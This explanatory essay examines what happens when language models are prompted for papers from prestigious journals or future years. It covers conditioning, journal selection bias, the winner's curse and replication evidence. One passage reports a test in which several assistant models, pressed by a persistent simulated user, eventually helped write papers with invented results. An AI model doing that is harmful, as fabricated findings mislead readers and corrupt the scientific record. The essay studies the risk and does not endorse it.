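# Prompting language models for papers from top journals or future years, and the pull towards striking claims

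## What it means to ask a predictor for a particular paper

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, to estimate what comes next. Given the first half of a news story, it writes a plausible second half. The training text includes scientific papers, so the program can continue a paper too. Some researchers have proposed producing new research by writing the opening of a paper worth having, perhaps with a famous name at the top or a date some years in the future, and having the model write the rest.

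Famous journals don't publish a representative sample of what scientists find, because editors and reviewers prefer results that are new, positive and surprising. If such results are also wrong more often than duller ones, a model that imitates these papers well may reproduce their errors along with their prose. Whether it does depends on several separate facts about journals and models, which are easy to confuse.

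### From a prompt to a document

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Anthropic and other AI companies start training a language model. In this first phase, called pre-training, the model is given the start of a document (a book, an article, a piece of code, a forum thread) and learns to predict what follows. Doing this well requires knowledge as well as a grasp of style. In the paper's example, a model needs to know how to multiply to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. Predicted text can therefore carry real knowledge, which is why the proposal to prompt a model for a paper from a top journal or a future year isn't silly.

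A language model can be seen as a *predictor* that estimates which text would most likely follow a given text in the world its training data came from. On this view, a prompt (the text a user types in) is evidence about which document the model is continuing, rather than a request. Supplying such evidence is called *conditioning*, and the evidence can be ordinary text or a label such as a source or a date.

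Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this into mathematics. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept" behind it, something like its type. A Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The model never sees the concept and has to infer it from the words so far. Written as a sum over kinds of document (they use an integral), the prediction is:

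P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(continuation | kind, prompt) × P(kind | prompt)

So the prompt shifts the weights on the kinds of document and narrows what can come next within each kind. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the weight settles on the right concept as the prompt supplies more examples, even when the prompt as a whole looks unlike anything in training. They assumed, among other things, that the model fits its training data exactly, and their experiments used small artificial datasets. The result lends some support to the document reading, but it doesn't measure how closely any commercial model follows that reading.

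Suppose a prompt consists of the title "Effect of nightly magnesium on memory in adults over 70: a randomised trial", then "*Nature Medicine*", then "March 2024", and nobody has ever run this trial.

The title indicates that there will be a treatment group, a placebo group, elderly volunteers and a memory test, but not what the result will be. The journal name then raises the weight on a published article in that journal and lowers it on a student thesis or a web page selling supplements. It also brings in whatever patterns the training text contains about that journal, such as the layout of its abstracts, the size of its trials and, possibly, the sort of result it prints. The date affects which methods and earlier papers can plausibly appear.

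The model then writes a fragment of a word at a time, using each fragment to help predict the next. Once it has written "improved", a small p-value and a hopeful closing sentence become likely, because abstracts that report an improvement tend to continue that way. The output is a *fabricated finding*, a reported result with no study or data behind it.

Some invented numbers show what the journal name can do by itself. Say 90% of the trials in the journal report that the treatment worked, against 60% of those in theses, and say the title alone leaves the predictor evenly split between journal and thesis. A positive result then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. Add the journal name, let the split move to 95 to 5, and the probability becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885. Magnesium has done nothing in the meantime. (Some of the rise could still be deserved, if better journals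 get the trials of better treatments. How much is deserved is most of the dispute.)

### The camera

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) give the fullest statement of the proposal in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, and they are frank about its main limit. They explain it with a thought experiment from an earlier report on AI safety, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which a predictor forecasts the footage of a security camera in a vault that holds a diamond. Its forecast for tomorrow shows the diamond in place. That forecast is correct if the diamond stays there, but it is equally correct if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens so that the picture looks the same, because the predictor only has to get the footage right.

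On their account, a language model also has a camera, which is the whole route from the world to the training data. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer's software scrapes it, filters it and cuts it into the fragments that the model processes. The model's output can reflect only what passes along this route. A user can therefore set conditions only on what a document contains or where it appears, not on what is true. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an *observation conditional*. Adding "the following result is correct" to the magnesium prompt only adds a sentence to the document, and plenty of incorrect papers contain similar sentences.

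Scientific results go through extra steps before they become published text. Somebody has to run the study, decide that it is worth writing up and get it past a journal. The *selection filter*, the process by which some results are written up, submitted and accepted while others are not, shapes what a predictor learns from, since a trial that was never written up leaves no text. A predictor that reproduces the filter's effects is therefore making no mistake by its own standard, because its task is to predict the text that results from this process.

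Conditioning on an event also changes the probabilities of what came before it. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, Hubinger and colleagues note, then the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, a magnesium paper with a positive result in *Nature Medicine* could have several histories. Magnesium may help memory, and a careful team showed it. Or it may do nothing, but a small trial found an effect by chance and the editors liked the result. The page may also be a parody. A good predictor weights each history by how readily it would have produced this document, so the chance result still gets some weight.

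Even naming a journal in the prompt is a weaker condition than requiring that the paper appeared there. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish typing "New York Times" from conditioning on an article that appears at the newspaper's own web address, which is the condition one would want. They think it would help if developers tagged every training document with its address and date, but a tag is still only an observation that someone could fake or get wrong.

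They were concerned with AI safety and wanted useful work from powerful models without having to trust the goals of an AI agent. They thought that predicting the writings of human researchers was the safest known way to get it. Their running example was alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and their prompts asked directly for a full solution. They call alignment "just an example task" and expect the same methods and problems in any task of similar difficulty, so these should largely apply to a biologist who wants a paper from *Nature*.

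*Conditioning Generative Models*, an earlier forum post by Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote the paper, assumes a model so good that it could report the results of "a chemistry experiment that has never been done before". Much depends on this assumption, because a predictor that couldn't work out the chemistry would still write a results section, but would base it on how such sections usually read rather than on what the experiment would show.

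### Venue, breakthrough and date

"*Nature*, 2040: a cure for Alzheimer's disease" contains three conditions, and each changes the inference in its own way.

The *venue* is the journal or conference in which a paper appears. *Nature* comes out weekly, so a model's training data can include a great many real papers from it. A prompt that names a venue doesn't specify what the paper found.

Asking for a breakthrough paper constrains what the paper claims. If the prompt asks for a paper on a new cure, the document has to announce one, whether or not the cure exists. Genuine examples are rare, so other explanations of the text become more plausible, such as hype, fiction or an April Fools' joke.

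A future date is odder, because no document in the training data was really written in the future. The model might extrapolate the course of research, or it might produce what someone today would write under a false date. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models they had in 2023 did the second.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly what happens when models are asked for a future paper without a famous venue or a breakthrough being specified. Models received the titles and abstracts of the few earlier papers that a real AI paper had drawn on most, then wrote the title and abstract of that later paper. The targets were ordinary papers from the preprint server arXiv. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each attempt from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real abstract. On this scale, a paraphrase of the original scored 10 and a random paper from the same field scored 1.27. GPT-5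 also graded its own attempts, which averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature. Returning one of the input papers at random scored 4.31, so GPT-5's margin was real but modest. Occasionally a forecast came very close, such as one that scored 9 for anticipating a method that detects unanswerable questions from a model's internal activity. But the score measures how similar the described contributions are, so a forecast can name the right method and still invent the numbers.

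### Base models and assistants

Everything so far describes a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text. People outside research almost always use an *assistant* instead, which is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and answer users.

How much an assistant differs from a base model is debated. Marks and colleagues explain that a crude assistant needs no further training. A developer lays out the input as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the base model continue the Assistant's part, which is conditioning again. Post-training then adjusts the model so that its replies suit the developer's preferences. They argue that the result is still largely a predictor, now predicting one particular character, though they are unsure how complete this picture is. Hubinger and colleagues had treated a similar idea as an open hypothesis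 in 2023. Two years later, in a comment on nostalgebraist's essay *the void* (2025), Hubinger wrote that the expectations a base model picks up from its training text "get massively swamped by post-training". The comment was about good and bad characters, not journals, but if it carries over, an assistant's habits in writing papers may come more from post-training than from the papers published in journals such as *Nature*.

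With an assistant, the prompt is again a request, which the assistant may refuse. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi of Anthropic and the physicist Paul Ginsparg, in which some prompts openly asked for fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request at the first attempt. When asked for a machine learning paper with invented benchmark results, xAI's Grok-4 in one instance wrote one and labelled it fictional. When the simulated user kept the conversation going, every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Refusal hardly applies to a base model, which would continue a paper with invented results like any other document.

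Early assistants behaved much like predictors when given a title and a journal. For *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts*, Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) took 50 papers from five leading medical journals, all published after ChatGPT's training data ended, and asked ChatGPT to write an abstract for each title in the style of its journal. ChatGPT made up the data in all 50, but its patient numbers correlated with the real ones (0.76 on a logarithmic scale), with large groups for common diseases and small ones for rare diseases. However, only 8 of the 50 abstracts followed the layout of the journal named in the prompt.

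Kim, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard*, repeated the exercise with 60 papers on spine surgery. ChatGPT matched the journal's format in 34 of 60 cases. Google's Bard matched it in only 6 of 54, because it used the same four headings whatever journal the prompt named. The conclusions agreed with the real paper's in 39 of 60 cases for ChatGPT and 36 of 54 for Bard, but a title can give away much of the conclusion, and Bard could search the web. In both studies, the output seems to have depended mostly on the title. These systems are old and layout is a crude measure, but if naming a journal barely changes the headings, there is little reason to think it changes anything subtler.

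### The argument in four premises

The worry about prompting for prestigious papers can be set out as an argument. A *striking claim* here means a reported finding that would be surprising, large or important if true.

1. Prestigious venues select for striking claims.
2. This selection makes the claims that pass it less reliable.
3. A predictor trained on the scientific literature has learned the association between these venues and claims of this kind.
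4. The predictor applies the association when it writes findings that it does not know.

The journals' own descriptions largely support the first premise. In a description that the University of Cambridge reproduces on its research pages, *Nature* lists "surprising conclusions" among its grounds for choosing papers. *Science*, in the version on the journal-review site SciRev, seeks "novel and broadly important data, syntheses, or concepts". These descriptions state what the journals aim to publish, which may differ from what their editors accept. The second premise is statistical and concerns what happens to estimates when they are selected for being large.

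One of the two premises about models can be true without the other. A model might have learned *Nature*'s reputation well enough to describe it, and still write the same magnesium result under any journal's name. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies the venue in a prompt and then checks the generated findings against the results of later real studies, so the case has to rest on separate evidence about each premise.

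If all four premises hold, asking a predictor for a paper in a top journal produces a more striking finding, and one less likely to be true, than asking the same question without naming the journal. A better predictor would only copy the filter more exactly, unless it could also predict the experiment's result.

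## How selecting striking results makes published claims less reliable

A journal that selects striking claims can end up less reliable than the research it selects from, even if every scientist is honest and every study is sound. This is the second premise of the argument, and some arithmetic is enough to show it.

The *prior probability* of a hypothesis is the chance, before anyone runs the study, that it is true. It is fairly high for the idea that a slightly larger dose of a working drug will also work, and low for the idea that magnesium brings back lost memories. *Statistical power* is the chance that a study detects a real effect, and it grows with the size of the effect and the number of people in the study. The *false positive rate* is the chance that a study reports an effect where there is none. Most fields tolerate a rate of 5%, which means they call a result positive, or "statistically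 significant", only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, combined these quantities in a formula. He wrote it with odds, but in probabilities it comes to:

share of positive results that are true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior))

### A thousand honest studies

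In an invented example of 1,000 studies, 800 test ordinary hypotheses, half of which are true, and 200 test surprising hypotheses, a tenth of which are true. Every study has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate.

| | Ordinary | Surprising | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True hypotheses | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| True positives (80% of the true) | 320 | 16 | 336 |
| False hypotheses | 400 | 180 | 580 |
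| False positives (5% of the false) | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| Share of positives that are true | 94% | 64% | 92% |

A positive result from a surprising study is wrong far more often than one from an ordinary study, even though the scientists ran both kinds equally well. The surprising studies test 180 false ideas and only 20 true ones, so even a small error rate produces nine false positives alongside 16 true positives. This hardly matters in the whole pool, because few of the studies are surprising.

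Now suppose a journal favours surprising results. It accepts 40% of the surprising positive results and 2% of the ordinary ones. Its editors can't tell which are true, so within each kind they accept true and false results at the same rate. On average the journal publishes 10 surprising papers and 6.8 ordinary ones. Of these 16.8 papers, 12.8 are right, which is 76%. Nearly one published paper in four is wrong, compared with about one in twelve in the pool.

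Competition can make this worse. Suppose ten teams independently test each surprising hypothesis, and readers hear only that at least one team got a positive result. This will almost certainly happen if the hypothesis is true, but there is still a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of it happening if the hypothesis is false. By Ioannidis's formula for this case, the share of such claims that are true falls from 64% to 22%.

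The weak point of the example is that it treats "surprising" as meaning "having a low prior probability". Only the low prior lowers reliability, and a result can be striking for other reasons. For instance, a large trial of a vaccine that most experts expected to work is important news, even though the expected result had a high prior probability. Selecting only papers like that would not make a journal less reliable. The size of the drop therefore depends on how often the striking results that editors choose are also improbable, which can't be worked out from a formula.

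Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected to the model itself. They argued that Ioannidis's proof was partly circular, because the model allowed even good studies to provide only modest evidence, though they agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect. Their objection applies to the claim that *most* findings are false, which the example above doesn't make, since it starts from a pool that is 92% true. Another objection is that the model treats effects as either present or absent. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) replaced those two categories with a continuous range of effect sizes and found that the model's conclusions generally hold, with some differences.

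### What careful review would have to achieve

The main objection is that prestigious journals also check papers more carefully, which could in principle cancel the whole effect. If reviewers at the journal in the example remove half of its false positives and none of its true findings, the share of true papers rises from 76% to about 86%. They would have to remove about 72% of the false positives, reducing them from four papers to just over one, to match the 92% in the unfiltered pool.

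Reviewers also reject good papers by mistake, so the condition is better put as a ratio. A false positive must be no more than about 28% as likely as a true finding to survive review. If reviewers reject a fifth of the true findings, they need to catch 78% of the false ones. This comparison is generous to the choosy journal because it assumes that nobody has reviewed the pool. If every journal's reviewers catch half of the false positives, the pool improves to 96% true findings while the choosy journal stays at 86%. The choosy journal's review therefore has to be much better than other journals' review.

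A false positive that arose by chance in a well-run study contains no mistake for reviewers to find, and reviewers often miss even planted mistakes. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors. A reviewer who finds three major errors may well recommend rejection, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that reading a manuscript closely removes three quarters of the false findings.

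In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) collected more than 20,000 test results from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts 6% of submissions. Editors tended to reject papers whose results only just reached significance, which should help, but outside reviewers favoured papers with significant results. Overall, the final drafts of accepted papers had much the same spread of test results as the rejected submissions. Selective review neither caused nor removed the suspicious pattern in the results here, though this is one journal in one field, and a statistically significant result is not necessarily true.

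More data does make published results more reliable. Suppose the journal in the example required a second, independent study of every finding before publication, with the same power and false positive rate. The second study would confirm 80% of the true findings but only 5% of the false ones, so 98% of the published results would be right. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens made this case for *replication*, a new study that repeats an earlier one to check its result, in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (2007). But prestigious journals try to publish discoveries first, and Brembs points out in *Reliable novelty* (2019) that a truly novel discovery cannot yet have been reproduced. A journal could still require the discoverers to repeat their own experiment.

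A stricter threshold also helps. If the journal accepted only results significant at the 1% level, from studies of the same size, it would lose 80% of its false positives and about a quarter of its true ones. 92% of the results it published would then be true, the same share as in the pool. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023) found a similar effect in clinical trials from top medical journals. It estimated the risk that a significant result is false at 14% under the usual 5% threshold and 4% under a 1% threshold. These risks are fairly low, and large samples are common in clinical trials.

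The reply therefore holds where a journal's extra care means bigger studies, repeated experiments or stricter thresholds, but probably fails where it means experts reading a manuscript. Brembs suspects that editors at higher-ranked journals put more emphasis on novelty but pay no more attention to rigour. If so, the reply fails for the journals that people would name in a prompt.

Editors may well select for both rigour and surprise. In *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, Richard McElreath shows that this makes the two qualities negatively correlated among accepted papers, even if they were unrelated before selection, because an exciting paper can get in with less rigour than a dull one. In McElreath's 2017 simulation, rigour and innovation start out with a mild positive correlation of 0.25, and the journal accepts the top tenth of papers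 on the sum of the two. An exact calculation for this setup gives a correlation of about −0.56 among accepted papers.

The accepted papers in that model are on average about 1.4 standard deviations more rigorous than the submissions, so the result doesn't show that top journals are unreliable. Among the accepted papers, though, the most exciting are still the least rigorous. A prompt that only names such a journal might therefore do no harm, while one that also asks for something astonishing would.

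### The winner's curse

Selecting striking results also inflates reported effect sizes, even when the effects are real, because estimates chosen for being large tend to exceed the true values. This tendency is called the *winner's curse*.

Suppose magnesium has a small real benefit, adding one point to a memory score, and the trial's standard error, the typical amount by which its estimate misses the truth by chance, is also one point. If many teams ran this trial, their estimates would form a bell curve around one point, and their average would be about right. But an estimate is significant at the 5% level only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 1.96 points. A trial that estimated the benefit correctly would therefore not be significant, and any trial that found a significant benefit would overstate it by at least 96%.

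To get the average, write θ for the true effect and c for the cut-off, both in standard errors. Leaving aside the rare estimates that are significant in the wrong direction (about one in a hundred of the significant ones here), the bell curve gives:

average significant estimate ≈ θ + φ(c − θ) / (1 − Φ(c − θ))

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of that point. For θ = 1 and c = 1.96, the formula gives 1 + 0.252/0.169, or about 2.5, so the average benefit reported in the significant magnesium trials is about two and a half times the true benefit. For a true effect of 2.8 standard errors, the average is 2.8 + 0.280/0.800 = 3.15, or about 1.13 times the true effect.

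The denominator is approximately the study's power, 17% in the first case and 80% in the second. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the inflation the exaggeration ratio and report a ratio of 1.12 for a study with 80% power. They find that it starts to be a problem when power drops below about 50%.

Gelman and Carlin use the example of a striking claim in a 2007 paper by Kanazawa. Based on a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans, the paper reported that very attractive parents were more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-born children, against 48% for everyone else, and the difference of 8 percentage points was statistically significant. But known influences on the sex ratio rarely change it by more than one or two points, and the standard error was 3.3 points, so an estimate had to be at least about 6.5 points to be significant. If the true difference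 were a full percentage point, which Gelman and Carlin consider far too high, a significant result would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) proved that the exaggeration ratio always falls as power rises, which earlier work had found by simulation. It also proved that the ratio rises as the significance cut-off becomes stricter, which complicates the case for strict thresholds. Moving the journal in the example to the 1% level restores the share of findings that are true, but where the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, it raises the exaggeration from 1.13 to about 1.24. Selecting significant results also makes reported margins of error less reliable. In the magnesium case, a 95% confidence interval from a significant trial contains the true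 value only about 84% of the time.

*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) stresses that the upward bias comes from selecting significant results and doesn't require bad methods. Replication results largely match what the theory predicts. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), even the 14 effects that replicated shrank to about 70% of their original size.

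Readers can correct for the winner's curse by *shrinkage*, which means moving an estimate towards a typical value. In van Zwet and Cator's simplest model, true effects in a field are scattered around zero with standard deviation τ, and the best guess at the true effect is the estimate multiplied by τ² / (τ² + standard error²). If τ equals the standard error, the best guess is half the estimate. A language model continuing a results section is unlikely to make this correction, because the paper it is imitating would report the uncorrected estimate.

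### Journals as bidders

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions. When oil companies bid for the right to drill on a piece of land, each estimates how much oil the land holds. Their average estimate may be about right, but the company with the highest estimate bids the most, so the winner tends to pay too much. Young, Ioannidis and Al-Ubaydli (2008), in *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science*, compared scientific publishing to such an auction. In their comparison, the bidders are individual study results, journals are the intermediaries that pick the most spectacular ones, and the people who rely on the published results are "cursed".

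The comparison fits best when several teams study the same question. If ten teams run the magnesium trial and a journal publishes the largest estimate, that estimate will average about 2.5 points when the true benefit is one point, even if the journal doesn't require statistical significance.

But a journal usually chooses between papers on quite different subjects, as if each company were bidding for a different piece of land. The land with the highest estimate then probably holds more oil than most, but less than estimated. How much less depends on how noisy the estimates are. If the standard deviation of true effects is three times the standard error, the shrinkage formula takes only 10% off a published estimate, however extreme it is. The winner's curse exists in both cases, but it is much weaker for a journal that publishes large, precise studies on varied questions than the auction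 story suggests.

The comparison with auctions also fails because the harm can fall on different people. An oil company that overbids loses its own money, and experienced bidders learn to bid lower. A journal that prints an exaggerated result may suffer little, at least at first, while doctors, patients and other scientists are harmed. Young and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and say they don't know whether senior scientists discount a high-profile paper the way experienced traders discount a price. They also acknowledge that economists dispute how much the winner's curse matters in real markets. One remedy they list is to formally adjust the claims in prestigious journals downward after publication, much as experienced bidders lower their bids before a sale.

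### Novelty, positive results and confident wording

"Striking" runs together several things that the selection filter can favour, and the arithmetic covers them unevenly.

It covers novelty best, since the fall from 92% to 76% comes entirely from the journal's preference for surprising hypotheses. That preference has a respectable defence. In *Which Findings Should Be Published?*, Frankel and Kasy (2022) asked which results a journal should print to improve decisions when space or readers' attention is limited. A result that changes no one's decisions has little value, so the best rule favours results that change beliefs a lot. They also proved that under any rule that depends on the estimate, the usual statistical methods no longer give valid answers for the published studies. Their defence relies on the data behind each paper, which can correct a mistaken belief. A prompt that imitates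 this kind of journal adds no such data, so it introduces the distortion without the benefit.

A preference for positive results is a separate problem, and the gap between what scientists find and what they publish is large. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports a comparison by Scheel and colleagues of 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for Registered Reports, so selective publication need not explain the whole gap. Much of this selection happens before a paper reaches any journal. In a set of 221 planned survey experiments that Brodeur and colleagues cite, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones.

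In the example, this preference does not lower the share of published claims that are true. The 1,000 studies yield 635 negative results, of which 87% are correct, compared with 92% of the positive results. But for surprising hypotheses, negative results are correct 98% of the time and positive results only 64% of the time. A journal that publishes only the positive results therefore leaves out the best evidence on the questions where its own papers are least reliable. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) modelled how a scientific community's confidence in a claim changes with each new publication, and found that false claims often become accepted as fact unless journals publish enough negative results.

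The table only counts findings as true or false, so it doesn't account for confident wording. Suppose a sound trial finds that magnesium slightly improves scores on one memory test in women over 70, and the abstract says that magnesium protects the ageing brain. That is an *overstated finding*, a claim stronger, larger or broader than the evidence behind it supports. Even a true result can be overstated, and a bigger trial or a stricter threshold wouldn't prevent it, because the fault is in the wording. Confident wording is also the easiest of these habits for a language model to copy, because it appears in the text of the paper, whereas a low prior probability or unpublished negative results do not.

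## Whether prestigious venues publish less reliable and more promotional papers

The arithmetic shows how favouring striking results could affect a journal, but not how it has affected *Nature*. To find out, some researchers have rerun published experiments and counted how many replicate. Others have compared high-ranked and lower-ranked journals on measurable features of their papers, such as sample sizes and misreported statistics. The reruns are much better known, but they provide little evidence about prestige.

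### Rerunning the experiments

In 2018 a team from five laboratories published replications of 21 social science experiments, four from *Nature* and 17 from *Science*. SRAI's *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018) reprints the opening of the team's paper, which explains how the experiments were chosen. Rather than pick papers that looked weak, the team took every experiment the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015 that tested a treatment on students or other easily recruited people and reported a statistically significant result. If a paper contained several studies, the team repeated the first one with a significant effect and focused on the result it considered most important in that study.

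Some of the claims were striking. FORRT's *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists "Analytic Thinking Promotes Religious Disbelief" and "Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind" (theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel). Others were less striking, such as one paper's explanation of why taking tests improves memory.

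Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62%) replicated, meaning that the new study found significant evidence for the original claim. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit whose staff took part, gave the details in *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). By other measures, the rate was between 57% and 67%. The effects were on average about half their original size, which the winner's curse would help to explain. The new samples were about five times larger on average, so chance probably explains few of the failures. Mistakes in the reruns might explain some, but the team had the original materials for all but one study. Other researchers had bet on the results in advance, and the betting correctly predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes. The bettors could hardly have foreseen which reruns would go wrong by accident, so they had presumably noticed something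 about the original papers, perhaps an implausible claim or weak statistics.

The 62% replication rate for the two most famous journals in science looks less poor beside the results of other projects that used the same test. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies, 97 of which had reported positive findings. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 economics experiments. The newest and broadest is SCORE, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report its attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers.

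| Original studies | Where they appeared | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| 21 social science experiments | *Nature* and *Science* | 62% |
| 18 economics experiments | Two leading economics journals | 61% |
| 164 social and behavioural papers | 54 well-known journals | 49% |
| 97 positive psychology findings | Three psychology journals | 36% |

*Nature* and *Science* rank highest, but this is not evidence that prestige makes papers more reliable, because the projects differed in many other ways.

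Sample size alone could account for a good part of the gap. The psychology project chose samples large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported. Those samples are too small if the original papers overstated the effects. A replication with a 90% chance of detecting the reported effect has only about a 37% chance if the true effect is half as big. The *Nature* and *Science* team planned for effects half the original size, and would have detected many of them.

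The projects also covered different kinds of research. The *Nature* and *Science* project included only experiments on people who are easy to recruit. SCORE included almost any quantitative study of human data, and many of its replications used existing datasets instead of new experiments. The *Nature* and *Science* project was also small, so its 13 successes out of 21 are compatible with a true replication rate anywhere from about 41% to 79%, by a standard formula.

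Most importantly, the table has no row for less prestigious journals. The economics experiments came from the *American Economic Review* and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which economists regard much as biologists regard *Nature*. The psychology project drew on journals such as *Psychological Science*. SCORE deliberately used well-known journals, and Tyner and colleagues acknowledge that lesser-known ones might have done better or worse.

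SCORE could still have compared its 54 journals with one another, but the main paper doesn't. It breaks the results down by discipline (from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, a spread that chance could easily produce), by year, and by whether the replication used new data, and leaves other correlates of success to later work. A companion paper, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, relates the outcomes to other possible signs of credibility and finds mostly weak associations, with a median correlation of 0.08. Its abstract doesn't mention journal rank. The SCORE data are public, so somebody could compare the journals, although the sample has only about three papers per journal.

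SCORE does show that large, well-reported effects also shrink in replications of papers published outside *Nature* and *Science*. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, the median effect fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Whatever inflates published findings affects research across the social sciences, and prestige could at most add to it.

Replications in other fields also often lack a comparison group of lower-ranked papers. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021), for example, selected 193 experiments from 53 papers, all of them high-impact.

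### Comparing journals directly

A fair test needs papers from both high-ranked and low-ranked journals. Most such studies rank journals by *impact factor*, which is roughly the average number of citations a journal's recent papers receive in a year. Impact factor is a crude measure with many critics, but Brembs (2018) points out in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* that it agrees well with how scientists rank the journals in their fields. This matters here because someone writing a prompt would go by a journal's reputation.

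Brembs's review gathers comparisons from about eight areas of research. The most informative is in genetics. Munafò and colleagues took 81 studies that had linked particular genes to psychiatric traits, and divided each study's reported effect by the pooled estimate from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. The higher the journal's impact factor, the more the study overestimated the effect and the smaller its sample was. Because each study was compared with the best estimate for its own question, the pattern can't be explained by top journals publishing work on harder subjects.

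Some of the difference between high-ranking and lower-ranking journals may be a difference between first studies and later ones. *Deep impact* (Brembs, Button and Munafò, 2013) describes a common sequence in which a high-ranking journal publishes the first report of a large effect, and lower-ranking journals then publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. This matters when deciding whether editors are to blame, but it matters less when predicting a paper's text, because naming a high-ranking journal in a prompt also makes it more likely that the paper is the first on its question.

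Elsewhere in the review, the differences are smaller or depend on the measure. Among 650 neuroscience studies, statistical power was unrelated to impact factor, but in cognitive neuroscience and psychology, higher-ranked journals published studies with less power. Among 2,671 papers on animal models of disease, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report assigning animals to treatments at random. Journal rank was unrelated to whether papers reported that the person judging the outcome didn't know which animals had received the treatment. Journals with above-average rates of a spreadsheet error, in which Excel turns gene names into dates, also ranked higher, though the researchers who found this suspected it was because those journals publish longer lists of genes.

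Brembs draws a cautious conclusion, that reliability doesn't depend on the journal, and a bolder one, that prestige may sometimes be a liability. The cautious one fits the evidence better. Brembs is a committed critic of journal rankings, and the review doesn't describe a systematic search for studies. It also states that no study shows higher-ranking journals publishing the soundest experiments. This is hard to reconcile with its section on medicine, where two of four studies found that higher-ranked journals met more of the criteria for good clinical evidence.

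*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) is a much larger comparison. From a collection of about 50,000 articles on behaviour and the brain, it used the 45,144 that reported at least two statistical tests. A program called statcheck had recalculated the p-values in these articles from the other figures printed beside them. About one article in eight had at least one error that changed whether a result counted as significant. Of these errors, 84% made a result look significant when it wasn't.

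On this measure the higher-ranked journals did better. The error rate fell from about four per 100 tests in the lowest-ranked journals to just under two in the highest. Almost all of the fall came between impact factors of 0 and 2, so it separates very obscure journals from the rest and doesn't distinguish good journals from famous ones. Times Higher Education's *Papers in high-impact journals 'have more statistical errors'* (2022), a news report on the study, got this result backwards in its headline. (The headline would have suited a smaller study of 18 journals that Brembs cites, which did find more such errors in higher-ranked journals.)

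Dougherty and Horne next measured the strength of the evidence behind nearly 300,000 significant results. For each result they calculated a *Bayes factor*, which here measures how much better the data fit an effect than no effect. They then converted it into a probability that the effect was real, which fell from about 0.90 in the lowest-ranked journals to 0.87 in the highest-ranked. The trend is clear across so many results, but it is too small to notice when choosing between two journals.

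Their third test used 190 attempts to replicate studies from 27 journals, of which 42% succeeded. Studies from higher-ranked journals replicated less often. Taken at face value, the estimate means that if a study in one journal has a 50% chance of replicating, a study in a journal with 2.7 times the impact factor has about a 31% chance. That would be a large effect, but the range of uncertainty runs from 19% to 44%, and the Bayes factor was only 1.5, which is very weak evidence of a relationship. The 190 studies also weren't a representative sample. Horne told Times Higher Education that the relationship between prestige and quality runs "very weakly in the opposite direction" from the one people expect.

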